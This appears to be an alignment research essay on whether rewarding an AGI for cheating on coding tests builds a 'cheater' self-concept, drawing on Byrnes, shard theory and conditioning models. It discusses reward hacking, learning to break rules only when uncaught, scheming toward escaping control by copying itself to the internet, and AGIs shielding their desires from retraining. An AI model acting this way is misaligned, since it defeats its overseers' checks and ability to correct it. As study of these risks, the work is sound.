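The four premises apply to good conduct as well as bad. If an AGI gets a reward for honest work while thinking "I do things properly", telling the truth elsewhere should become more attractive to it. Anyone who expects a few rewarded cheats to corrupt an AGI should therefore also expect many rewarded honest tasks to improve it.

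The two effects needn't cancel out. An AGI could come to like both being honest and being a cheat, and its behavior would then depend on which came to mind.

One successful cheat might still affect the AGI's self-concept more than one honest task. Honest work is routine, so the AGI expects the reward and has little reason to think about its character. A first cheat is more surprising and more likely to make it think about what it is doing. The programmer could get a comparable effect from honesty by rewarding it when it is difficult. For example, the AGI might admit that it can't get leap years to work, expecting a poor rating, and get a good one. The reward would be a surprise, and it would probably come while the AGI was thinking about its own honesty.

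### What shard theory implies

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how people's values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. In their example, a baby enjoys juice from a pouch and gradually learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it and keep track of where it might be. The reward strengthens whatever thinking helped the baby get the juice.

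Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies this to AI. When you eat pizza with friends, the reward might reinforce thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". It doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward and reinforce them. But if you were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, you would become more motivated by reward. Turner also imagines an agent that gets rewards for putting away trash in a blue room. We wouldn't expect it to start putting trash away to make the wall blue, and he sees no more reason to expect it to do so to get reward.

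By the same reasoning, a reward for cheating wouldn't create the thought "I am someone who cheats", but it could strengthen that thought if it had helped to produce the cheat. This condition is stricter than Byrnes's, which requires only that the thought be active. If the AGI copied the answers because it was stuck, and the thought of being a cheat only accompanied the copying, shard theory gives less reason to expect that thought to gain influence. If the AGI copied them partly because it saw itself as a cheat, that thought should get credit.

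Turner also suggests that it's easier to update a system along lines it already uses. Someone who runs from wolves and then gets scared by a bear might learn to run from large furry animals in general. An AGI that already sorted its actions into honest and dishonest ones might learn something about dishonesty from a reward for copying answers, whereas an AGI without those categories would learn something narrower.

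The essay gives premise 1 only limited support. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A 2023 note restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly without planning through a world-model. Turner thinks the main lessons also apply to model-based systems, but expects the setup to strongly affect which values form.

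Shard theory also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. If values are tied to the contexts where they formed, a liking for cheating learned from test suites might stay inactive in casual conversation. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's learning less local. A self-concept could be one of these influences, since the AGI can apply "I am someone who cheats" in a conversation as easily as in a programming task.

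### When the argument works

The argument works if the value function receives the trait concept, the AGI applies that concept to itself while cheating, and the concept is still active when an unexpectedly good reward arrives. Any existing dislike of cheats must be weak enough that the AGI goes ahead with the plan without redescribing it. Thinking about the other misconduct must also bring the trait to mind. Deliberate, secret cheating by an AGI that has read a lot about people and doesn't much mind being a cheat could meet all these conditions, but open or habitual cheating probably wouldn't.

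Even if all four premises hold, the effect may be tiny. If S is only 0.2 active both at the reward and in the later thought, with T and R as before, the misdeed gains 0.004 from the first reward while the trick gains 0.129, about thirty times as much. If S is fully active both times, the misdeed gains 0.1 and the trick gains 0.225. The AGI is likely to behave noticeably worse outside its programming tasks only in the second case.

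## The argument that repeated reward settles on actions and outcomes

An AGI that copies test answers a hundred times won't think the same thing each time. Sometimes it may think of itself as a cheat, and sometimes only of the dates it is copying. The grading script issues the same reward either way. Byrnes has argued that, over many rewards, this variation removes value from the thoughts behind an act and leaves it on the act and its results. If he is right, the AGI's self-concept could gain value the first few times it cheats and then lose it.

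He makes the argument in *Self-dialogue*, which he wrote in 2025 as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, because he had strong intuitions on both sides and didn't know which would win. It concerns what he calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on outward behavior and the state of the world. The grading script is an example, since it has no access to the AGI's thoughts. (A reward that did depend on thoughts could favor one motive over another, and Byrnes thinks human social instincts work that way.)

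### How motives drop out

The optimist argues from Byrnes's own credit rule that if good motives tend to come before reward, they should start to feel good in themselves. The pessimist replies with an example in which an AGI gets a reward for "saying X because I believe X". Sooner or later it will say X when it is only 95 percent sure, and get the same reward. Then it will try 90 percent, and so on. Eventually the value function has enough data to learn that saying X predicts the reward whether or not the AGI believes it.

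A person who doesn't want to become a smoker can choose never to smoke. The pessimist thinks an AGI will find it much harder to keep its thoughts from varying, so it will come across these cases whether it wants to or not.

The same thing happens in the three-concept example. Suppose the AGI alternates between copying answers with the self-concept S half active, (1, 0.5, 0.5), and copying them without it, (1, 0.5, 0), and gets a reward of 1 each time. Both thoughts can be worth 1 only if S has no weight, and an AGI that starts with all weights at zero ends up with weights of (0.8, 0.4, 0) on the trick, the unearned pass and the self-concept. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on S climbs to about 0.18 over the first twenty or so rewards, then halves about every 110 rewards.

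How fast this happens depends on how much the AGI's thoughts vary. Suppose S only moves between 0.5 and 0.45, a drop like the one from full belief to 90 percent. Its weight then climbs to about 0.32 and takes roughly 12,000 rewards to fall by half. The pessimist's example correctly shows where learning ends up, but small changes of motive give the value function very little to learn from. An AGI that thinks about itself almost the same way each time it cheats could keep most of its self-concept credit for years.

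The argument also assumes that the motive doesn't affect the result. Even a behaviorist reward can depend on motives indirectly, if some motives lead to better performance. Soubki and colleagues found in their simulation that traits correlated with low-quality actions became rarer. Suppose an AGI that thinks of itself as a cheat covers its tracks better, so that it always gets the reward when S is half active but only 80 percent of the time when S is inactive. The weights then settle at (0.64, 0.32, 0.4). S ends up at 0.4, above the 0.333 it had when the AGI repeated the same thought every time, because it now helps to predict the reward. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument as applied to self-concepts.

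For language models, some researchers expect the opposite of what the pessimist predicts. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, proposes a framework in which a highly rewarded behavior also reinforces the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. The two views overlap, though. If the AGI almost always copies answers for the same reason, the value function can't separate the act from the reason, so reward reinforces both. Reward settles on the act alone only when the AGI does the same thing for different reasons and gets the same reward. Puria also warns that researchers can't yet reliably predict which motive a change in training will reinforce.

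### Concepts that compete for credit

Whether a concept keeps its value depends on what else predicts the reward. The Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning makes this explicit:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the value of one cue, and ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present. λ is the total value the reward can support, αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. This is essentially the earlier update rule in different letters, with one error shared by all the cues.

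The model accounts for an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in the late 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a noise meant an electric shock was coming. He then presented a light and the noise together before the same shock. These rats later showed little fear of the light alone, whereas rats that had experienced the light and noise together from the start were very afraid of it. For the first group, the noise already predicted the shock, so there was no prediction error from which to learn about the light.

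Byrnes describes credit assignment as "Finders Keepers". Once the brain can predict a reward well, the prediction error disappears, so the first good predictor tends to stay. Because of blocking, he later added a note that his claim earlier in the dialogue, that things come to seem good when they immediately precede reward, was too strong. In one of his examples, the feeling of a massage chair on your back lasts throughout the massage and probably gets most of the credit, which leaves little for the chair itself.

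Blocking means that the order of events can decide whether the self-concept gets anything. Take the AGI that copies answers while thinking of this as "reading the requirements closely". After many rewards its weights are (0.8, 0.4, 0). A programmer then explains that this is cheating, and from then on S is half active whenever the AGI copies. The thought is still worth 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 = 1, so the next reward produces no error and S gains nothing from it. An AGI that had thought of itself as a cheat from the first attempt would have 0.333 on S. (Value can still reach S from other thoughts that tend to follow it, which blocking doesn't prevent.)

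Honest work can block credit too. Suppose the AGI has passed so many tests honestly that it already values the idea of passing at 1. If it is confident that copying will work, it also values the plan to pass by copying at 1 before it starts. It then cheats because it already wants to pass, and succeeding doesn't change what it likes.

What the AGI perceives just before the reward also matters. In one of the pessimist's stories, a machine gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You come to want the cookies rather than care about clouds, and you would break into the machine if you could. In the optimist's version, there is no cookie, and someone behind a one-way mirror triggers a hidden implant in your brain whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to like looking at wispy clouds, and you wouldn't immediately stop if you learned about the implant.

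For the date-conversion AGI, the message "20 of 20 tests passed" works like the cookie because it comes right before the reward and predicts it perfectly. Without the message, more of the credit should go to whatever the AGI was already thinking, including the trick and possibly the self-concept. Byrnes's optimist recommends hiding the grading so that the AGI doesn't learn to want control of the reward button. That might work, but it would also remove a message that would otherwise get some of the credit.

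### Varied tricks and contrasting cases

So far the AGI has used one trick. Suppose it learns n different tricks, each fully active when used, and that R and S are half active every time. It practices them all until each is worth 1. If each trick ends up with a weight of c, then R and S, which learn half as much from each reward but learn from every trick, end up with nc/2 each. The thought of using any one trick is worth

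c + ½(nc/2) + ½(nc/2) = c + nc/2 = 1

so c = 2/(n + 2), and R and S each have a weight of n/(n + 2). With one trick, that is 0.333. With ten it is 0.833, and each trick's own weight has fallen to 0.167. The more varied the cheating, the more the credit moves to what the cheats have in common.

By contrast, suppose S is sometimes active on its own when the AGI gets no reward. For example, the AGI might try to impress someone by being a clever rogue and get nothing for it. S must then be worth zero by itself, so the credit for the trick moves to T and R.

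| What the AGI experiences | Each trick | R | S | New cheat | Misdeed sharing only S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trick | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Ten tricks | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.417 |
| One trick, and S sometimes active without reward | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Ten tricks, and S sometimes active without reward | 0.286 | 1.429 | 0 | 0.714 | 0 |
| One trick, and unearned passes that come by luck | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

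In the fourth row, where the self-concept credit is removed, the AGI has no liking for being a cheat, so it wouldn't mislead anyone in a casual conversation just for the sake of it. But it is very interested in unearned passes, and it values a cheat it has never tried at 0.714, more than twice as much as in the first row.

R and S occur together every time the AGI repeats the same cheat, but the last row shows how R can occur without S. Suppose a bug in the grading script sometimes passes broken but honest work. The AGI notices that it has a pass it didn't earn, but has no reason to think of itself as a cheat. R now predicts the reward on its own, so it gets all of the credit.

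The optimist makes a similar argument about an AGI whose best way to get reward is to recharge batteries under certain conditions. After exhaustive training, it does exactly that, but it might want recharged batteries for their own sake or only as a way to get reward. You can't tell which until it moves to a new environment where recharging batteries is no longer the best way to get reward. The pessimist had argued that complete learning would leave the AGI caring only about reward, but drops that claim in response.

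A sense of self that is active in every thought still gives cheating no advantage, but it can receive some of the credit for a while. If a feature that is always fully active is added to the three concepts, one trick alone leaves weights of 0.4 on T, 0.2 on R, 0.2 on S and 0.4 on the constant feature. Once failures push the constant feature's weight back towards zero, the credit returns to the other three. The same would be true of S in an AGI that constantly thought of itself as a cheat.

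### Variety with a fixed number of rewards

In the table, each AGI practices for as long as it needs. In reality, learning ten tricks leaves less time for each. With ten rewards in total and a learning rate of 0.1, an AGI that uses the same trick every time ends up with 0.268 on S. One that uses ten different tricks once each ends up with 0.401, although no single trick has gained more than 0.1. So variety favors the shared concepts even when the number of rewards stays the same.

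Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, reaches a related conclusion. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

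Neither work is about self-concepts. Many tricks involve being a cheat, but they also involve getting an unearned pass and doing whatever the grader scores highly. More variety in the tricks makes the AGI more likely to learn a general lesson, but doesn't determine which one. The evidence from real models is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of an OpenAI model sided more with their grader, but vigji tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

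### Breaking rules without getting caught

Even if the value function ignores what the AGI thinks of itself, the result may not be safe. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a behaviorist reward function can punish only the lies that somebody notices. An AGI can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it, and no programmer will catch every violation. So the AGI gets inconsistent rewards for following the rules, but consistent rewards for following them unless it can get away with breaking them. Byrnes expects the value function to settle on the second pattern.

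This lesson is broader than a single trick, but it doesn't require the AGI to have any view of its own character. It is close to concept R in the example, except that the outcome is anything the AGI might want, rather than a pass.

Cue competition shows why punishment may not help. Let B stand for breaking a rule and K for getting caught. Suppose an uncaught violation gets a reward of 1 and a caught one gets −1. If the AGI can tell in advance whether it will be caught, B gets a weight of 1 and K gets −2. If the programmers increase the punishment to −10, K falls to −11 but B stays at 1. Suppose also that a self-concept S is half active whenever the AGI breaks a rule. B and S then share the credit, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and the punishment is still credited entirely to K. An AGI could hate getting caught but still like both the violation and the idea of being someone who commits it.

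Byrnes gives the example of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting to take everyone to a country that won't send them back. Nobody would expect him to stay, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to escape. Byrnes compares this with buying a bad scone, which teaches you about that scone but doesn't stop you wanting good ones. He therefore thinks that honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave unnoticed, are worth using as a check but can't train an AGI out of wanting real opportunities.

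By the same calculation, punishment could work if the AGI can't yet tell which violations will get caught. K then isn't active when it decides, and B's weight reflects the average result. If the programmers catch 80 percent of violations, that average is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the AGI comes to dislike breaking rules. The optimist hopes for something like this. A weak AGI can't distinguish a honeypot from a real opportunity, so good enough supervision early on might give it a general dislike of breaking rules, which it could later decide to keep. The pessimist replies that the supervision would also have to catch flattery, slanted descriptions and small omissions, and that the AGI will get away with many of these from the start and learn to tell which ones get caught.

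The optimist then cites an argument by Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback. Suppose you break a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. You could tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, make a weak attempt to hide it, or buy an identical vase and tell an elaborate set of lies. The owner will rate the first option well, and also the last, because they never find out. They will rate the two in between worse. If ratings follow this pattern, an AGI that starts out honest would have to go through a period of poorly rated behavior before it reached successful deception, and might never get there.

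The pessimist answers that small deceptions often succeed. If an AGI leaves out something barely worth mentioning, the omission will usually go unnoticed, and the AGI can work up to larger deceptions. Byrnes gave this gradual escalation more prominence in the first version of his essay, then played it down after a reader's comments. The main argument doesn't depend on it, since the AGI still learns from imperfect supervision however it reaches its first uncaught violation.

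Another objection is that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so learning should favor it. Byrnes replies that a game-playing program can already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue. A preference for simplicity can decide between lessons that fit the data equally well, but here the AGI has direct experience of breaking rules without being caught.

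### From small violations to scheming

In the final argument, the pessimist says that behaviorist rewards lead to motivations about behavior, and that because graders inevitably make mistakes, the AGI becomes motivated to do whatever scores well. That would give it a reason to secretly get a helper AGI onto the internet to copy itself and seek power, so it would want to do this if it got the chance. Byrnes calls this scheming, meaning that the AGI pretends to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to escape control or do something extremely harmful. The dialogue ends with the pessimist declaring victory, though the optimist isn't entirely satisfied and accuses the pessimist of "motivated stopping".

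By then both the optimist and the pessimist have conceded a lot. The pessimist began by claiming that the AGI would care explicitly about getting human approval, and they now agree that this could happen but might be avoidable. The best case they can find is an AGI that dislikes "cheating in an externally legible way" without thinking about approval. Both consider even this bad, because cheating that leaves no visible trace would still appeal to the AGI.

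The helper on the internet would be useful for almost any goal. It could buy more computing power if the AGI wanted to win video games, or run experiments or hire ghostwriters if the AGI wanted to write a great scientific paper. The AGI could want the helper for these reasons without liking being a cheat, or even having a concept of itself as one.

Byrnes admits that this part of the argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the most effective strategy. An AGI could also like small uncaught violations without wanting to launch a copy of itself onto the internet. In the overlap formula, rewards for copying test answers make escape more attractive only if the thoughts of copying and escaping activate a shared concept, such as getting away with something. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on spillover as much as the self-concept argument does. Its advantage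 is that "getting away with it" predicts reward better than "I am someone who cheats", which also applies when the AGI is caught.

The AGI could also form a self-concept afterwards. Byrnes notes that someone who enjoys twenty dishes with cashews will probably notice the pattern and start saying that they love food with cashews. An AGI that kept enjoying its uncaught violations might likewise conclude "I'm the kind of agent who likes getting away with things". This would start as an accurate belief about its desires. The violations would already predict the reward by then, so the description would get little new credit because of blocking, though it could gain some value from the pleasant thoughts it brings to mind.

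### When learning stops short

All of these end points assume that the AGI keeps having the relevant experiences and learning from them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers what happens when it doesn't.

An AGI may avoid experiences that would change what it wants, as Byrnes does by never smoking. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Whether it is good depends on what the AGI already wants. One that dislikes cheats might refuse to open the test file because it expects that getting away with it would tempt it to cheat again. One that enjoys being a rogue might turn down jobs where being a rogue is never rewarded. Those jobs are the contrasting cases that would have removed the value from S. If it had access to its own code, it could simply reduce its learning rate.

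Byrnes thinks AGIs will usually want to protect their desires, because an agent with plans for the future has a reason to stay committed to them. Someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament wouldn't take a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But he doesn't consider this inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want and describe themselves as older and wiser. In the dialogue, the pessimist doubts that this would save good motives, because by the time the AGI is capable enough to protect its desires on purpose, it will already have learned from many uncaught violations.

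Some desires may last because nothing corrects them. If the AGI daydreams about being a clever rogue and the valence guess is positive, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence to override it with, so there is no error and S keeps its value. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why someone can remain terrified of harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters. The contrasting cases in the table would therefore have to involve a real disappointment, and an idle thought that brought no reward might not count.

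The maze agents suggest that disuse needn't erase the value on S either. The dialogue considers a claim by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose that training would dismantle the machinery behind a secret plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. The pessimist points out that language models retain the name of an obscure street in Minnesota through billions of examples where it is useless. Pope and Belrose's claim is more plausible for a plan that the system has to think about constantly than for a liking that rarely comes up.

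Programmers could also stop the learning by fixing the value function after a certain amount of training. Byrnes thinks a single cutoff is too crude, because the AGI may learn the wrong lesson first. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people are visibly annoyed when they catch it. A badly timed cutoff could also lock in the self-concept. When the AGI alternated between copying with and without S, the weight on S was highest after about twenty rewards. Fixing the value function then would have kept the weight near its peak, although another 500 rewards would have reduced it almost to zero.

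## Rewards that depend on what the agent thinks of itself

A grading script gives the same reward whether or not the AGI thinks of itself as a cheat, which is why varied experience can remove the value from the self-concept S. Programmers could instead write a reward function that depends partly on the AGI's thoughts. If thinking "I am someone who cheats" changed the reward, S would help predict the reward. The value function would then keep some weight on S, positive or negative, no matter how often the AGI cheated.

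Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), also calls such rewards interpretability-based, because they depend on reading what a network represents. They are rare in AI research, but one example is a curiosity reward, which a program gets for encountering something new to it. Byrnes notes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so a reward isn't safe just because it depends on the agent's thoughts.

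In his model of the brain, a Thought Assessor can learn to send a signal whenever a thought involves, for example, another person's displeasure. An innate rule in the Steering Subsystem can then turn that signal into a negative reward.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes says a desire can have consequences in three ways: you may act on it, other people may detect it, or your own reward function may respond to it. He thinks people's feelings about their own desires come mostly from their reward function, and a little from detection by others, since people are imperfect at hiding their intentions. Being a cheat could lead to reward in the same three ways, but with a grading script, only acting on the desire has any effect.

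### From approval to pride

Byrnes's main human example is Approval Reward, which starts with interactions between real people. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems to feel good, and bad if she seems annoyed. Byrnes thinks these reactions are innate rewards, like the pleasure of eating when hungry. They lead you to want Zoe to like you and what you are doing.

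You then get some of the same reward when Zoe is absent, because you picture how she would react. This goes further than an ordinary valence guess, because the generalization happens inside the reward function. Imagined approval therefore produces actual reward, which can train the value function.

People can get this reward whenever they like, and Byrnes thinks it probably arrives thousands of times a day. If you often imagine people you admire approving of some trait of yours, it comes to feel good to think of yourself as having that trait. That feeling is pride, and shame develops the same way from imagined disapproval. Pride can also reward dull work before the work produces results. In Byrnes's example, someone who is saving for three months to buy a car usually enjoys, from the first day, being a person with a sensible plan.

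Rewarding good conduct doesn't produce pride by itself. Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting you to notice it following the rules, and to pursue that ruthlessly. By the same reasoning, a grading script can't make an AGI proud of cheating. A brain-like AGI would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers wrote one, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

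His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) sketches what they would need. The AGI must have concepts of human emotions that the reward code can identify, it must use those concepts when it thinks about people, and the resulting thoughts must trigger the reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI form the concepts by watching people, perhaps on YouTube. Programmers would then find and label those concepts in its world-model.

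Once pride exists, it can stop a plan before the AGI carries it out. Byrnes gives a human example in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex is proud of his honesty and admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking him honest, the real Hugh would be impressed. But while Alex is still considering the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad, so Alex drops it unless something else outweighs the feeling.

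### What shame does to the prediction error

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the date-conversion AGI has Approval Reward and admires a programmer who dislikes cheating. It gets +1 for passing the tests and −0.6 from shame whenever S is half active. In the original example, the value function had output 0.3 beforehand, so the error was 0.7. If the shame arrives together with the task reward, the error is

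δ = 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1

The cheat still went slightly better than expected, so every active concept gains a little value, including S. If the AGI had expected more than 0.4, the error would have been negative and the trick would have lost value along with S.

Shame therefore doesn't guarantee that the AGI will dislike being a cheat. If all the weights start at zero and the AGI thinks the same thing every time, with activities of (1, 0.5, 0.5), the weights on the trick, the unearned pass and S end up at (0.267, 0.133, 0.133). The AGI still likes being a cheat, though less than it would have without shame.

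Now suppose S is half active every other time the AGI cheats and inactive otherwise. The total reward is 0.4 when the AGI thinks of itself as a cheater and 1 when it doesn't. S now predicts a lower reward, and the weights settle at (0.8, 0.4, −1.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on S stays positive until the 17th cheat, then falls towards −1.2 over several hundred more.

If the AGI were proud of being a cheat, so that thinking of itself as one added 0.6 instead of subtracting it, S would settle at +1.2. The thought of misleading someone in conversation, which half activates S, would then be worth 0.6, and more practice wouldn't remove that value. Approval Reward can therefore make the self-concept a lasting target of credit, but whether the AGI likes or dislikes being a cheat depends on whose approval it imagines.

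Shame works better if it comes early. Suppose the trick has a valence guess of 0.4 and the AGI feels the −0.6 of shame as soon as it considers copying the answers. If the two add up, the plan's valence is −0.2. The AGI discards the plan, so the grading script never rewards it. The same shame wouldn't stop an AGI that had already practiced the trick until its valence guess reached 1.

### Two ways to become proud of cheating

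Byrnes describes two routes by which a trait can enter someone's proud self-image. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends or favorite celebrities think wine is wonderful. When Bob talks about wine, his friends feel good and he gets Approval Reward. Later he can get that reward by imagining their reaction, and he becomes proud of knowing about wine.

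On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving to drink wine. Byrnes suggests two mechanisms that could turn this into pride. In the first, Bob finds it exciting to see someone enthusing about wine, and the excitement turns into admiration for that person. He then wants the approval of the people he admires, who admire connoisseurs.

Byrnes is much less sure of the second mechanism, which he calls "internal cross-talk". He used to attribute it to people assuming that others share their tastes. A smart AGI would probably correct a false belief like that, and might then stop feeling the pride. He now leans towards some kind of interference between thoughts, which would be more likely to persist as the AGI learned more. But he is still "quite uncertain" and wants to settle the question because a lot depends on the answer.

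Either route could make an AGI proud of cheating. On the person-first route, it would need to admire someone who approves of cheating, such as a hacker who enjoys a clever exploit. Byrnes thinks programmers could use a video classifier to select whose approval the AGI wants, which would give them more control than parents have over whom their children admire.

The programmers might have less control over whom the AGI imagines. A commenter on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* described replacing the abstract person whose approval they sought with a fictional type they chose. The commenter then began to feel proud of doing things for selfish benefit, which had almost never happened before. This is one person's account of their own mind, but an AGI might have the same temptation, because the Thought Generator keeps thoughts that feel good and imagining an impressed hacker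 would feel better than imagining a disappointed programmer.

The desire-first route is the greater danger when cheating keeps getting rewarded, because it doesn't require anyone around the AGI to approve of cheating. After many rewards, the AGI likes copying answers and getting passes it didn't earn. Suppose it then reads about a student who fooled every examiner for years. The story activates concepts the AGI likes, so it finds the student exciting and comes to admire him. It imagines what he would think of its own tricks, and being that sort of agent starts to feel good.

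It may not matter that Bob's pleasure in wine is innate whereas the AGI learned to like unearned passes. In another of Byrnes's examples, people learn from experience that it is good to have compassionate friends, and they end up proud of being compassionate themselves. A more serious doubt is that the AGI might admire the student's ingenuity more than his dishonesty, in which case it might become proud of finding loopholes without wanting to lie in conversation.

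### Looking honest

Byrnes hopes to use the desire-first route to make an AGI proud of being honest. Any capable agent tries to avoid confusion because it gets in the way of its goals, but he thinks an innate dislike of confusion, along with delight in understanding things, can grow into pride in sharing true and clear ideas. He explains his own scrupulousness about honesty this way. In the cheating case, however, enjoyment of easy passes could grow into pride through the same mechanism. The programmers would therefore want the AGI to enjoy understanding leap years more than it enjoyed getting past the tests.

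Byrnes is less confident in the person-first route. If an AGI wants Hugh's approval, Hugh will express approval on every occasion when he approves, including some that don't involve honesty. Byrnes therefore expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty. A system that learns by prediction naturally learns how it comes across, because that helps it predict what the other person will do next.

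Alex avoids this problem only because his imagined Hugh reacts to the plan. An AGI might instead imagine Hugh looking at the finished work, with twenty tests passed and no sign of how they were passed, which would cause no shame. If Hugh's praise were worth 0.6, a well-hidden cheat would earn a total reward of 1.6, and some of the credit would go to looking like an honest worker.

### Omega and the aliens

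Even sincere shame might wear off if the AGI kept cheating in private and nothing bad happened. Byrnes addresses a similar problem for compassion with the "Omega hates aliens" thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*.

Omega, an all-powerful being, offers Byrnes a button. Pressing it puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien who is too far away ever to affect him. In return, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from getting HIV. Nobody will ever know, and Byrnes presses it. Omega comes back every day with a worse deal. By day 10, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse, and he refuses.

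An AGI with a behaviorist reward function could go through much the same sequence, getting away with small violations and then larger ones, and would come to like committing them. Byrnes doesn't come to like hurting aliens, because his reward function responds to his thoughts, and thinking about their suffering triggers a negative reward as immediate as the pain of a stubbed toe.

For this to happen, his brain has to treat creatures he has never met as something like people. Byrnes proposes that the brain does this with a learned detector. Innate circuits respond to human faces, voices and touch, and while they are active, the detector learns to recognize thoughts that involve a person. When nobody is present, the detector's learning rate drops to zero, but it can still respond to thoughts. Gains he makes in private therefore can't train it to ignore absent victims.

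In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says he had overestimated the importance of the pause in learning. He now thinks the pause by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion. The key feature of the Omega case is that the reward depends on his belief about whether the aliens are happy. Similarly, an AGI's shame would have to depend on its belief that it had cheated. If the shame depended on the prospect of someone noticing, pausing the updates would only preserve a fear of getting caught, which wouldn't restrain an AGI that was sure nobody would find out.

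### Three agents, one cheat

Suppose three AGIs copy test answers in private many times, with S half active every other time. All three get +1 for each pass:

- The first has only the behaviorist reward.
- The second also feels shame, starting at −0.6, but the model that produces the shame keeps learning when nobody is around. If each unnoticed cheat weakens the shame by 10 percent, it is down to about −0.07 after twenty cheats.
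- The third feels the same shame, but the model behind it learns only when people are present, so the shame stays at −0.6. It depends on the AGI's belief that it is cheating.

The value function itself keeps learning in all three. The table shows where its weights settle, with the same later thoughts as before. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Agent | Final weights on T, R, S | Trick, with S half active | Different cheat | Misdeed sharing only S |
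|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorist reward only | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Approval Reward, always updating | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Approval Reward, selective updating | 0.8, 0.4, −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The second AGI starts out ashamed but ends up the same as the first. The third comes to dislike being a cheat, so it decides against looking for a lenient reviewer and doesn't want to mislead anyone in conversation. It couldn't learn this dislike if its value function received no self-related concepts. But it still copies test answers, because the trick is worth 0.4 even when the AGI knows it is cheating.

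The trick is worth 1 to the third AGI when it isn't thinking about itself, so it also has a reason to keep S out of mind. Byrnes similarly says that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, based partly on which feels better.

Pausing the updates can also cause problems. Suppose the AGI learned what to be ashamed of from people's reactions to copied answers and false reports. If the updates stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its idea of cheating may no longer cover what its programmers would object to. If the updates continue, the AGI will eventually reach situations where people's reactions no longer match what the programmers wanted. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He finds both options unappealing, but if he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do.

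### Would pride survive in a far more powerful agent?

Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, and his notes include a debate with himself about power. The pessimistic side argues that approval keeps people honest mainly because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A much more powerful AGI could devise lies so safe that it would never imagine being caught. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

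The optimist replies that pride doesn't need a real audience. People try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes also examines his own fear of getting caught lying. He feels it even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet annoying someone by disagreeing publicly hardly bothers him if he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mostly fears failing to be honest and correct.

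The pessimist then argues that pride still needs occasional contact with real approval and disapproval, since people start to think and behave badly in isolation or when they have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is a single, debatable example, so it doesn't settle much. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups.

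A commenter on the Omega scenario suspected that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that fear of punishment and dependence on other people explain more good behavior than social instincts do. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, not how common they are.

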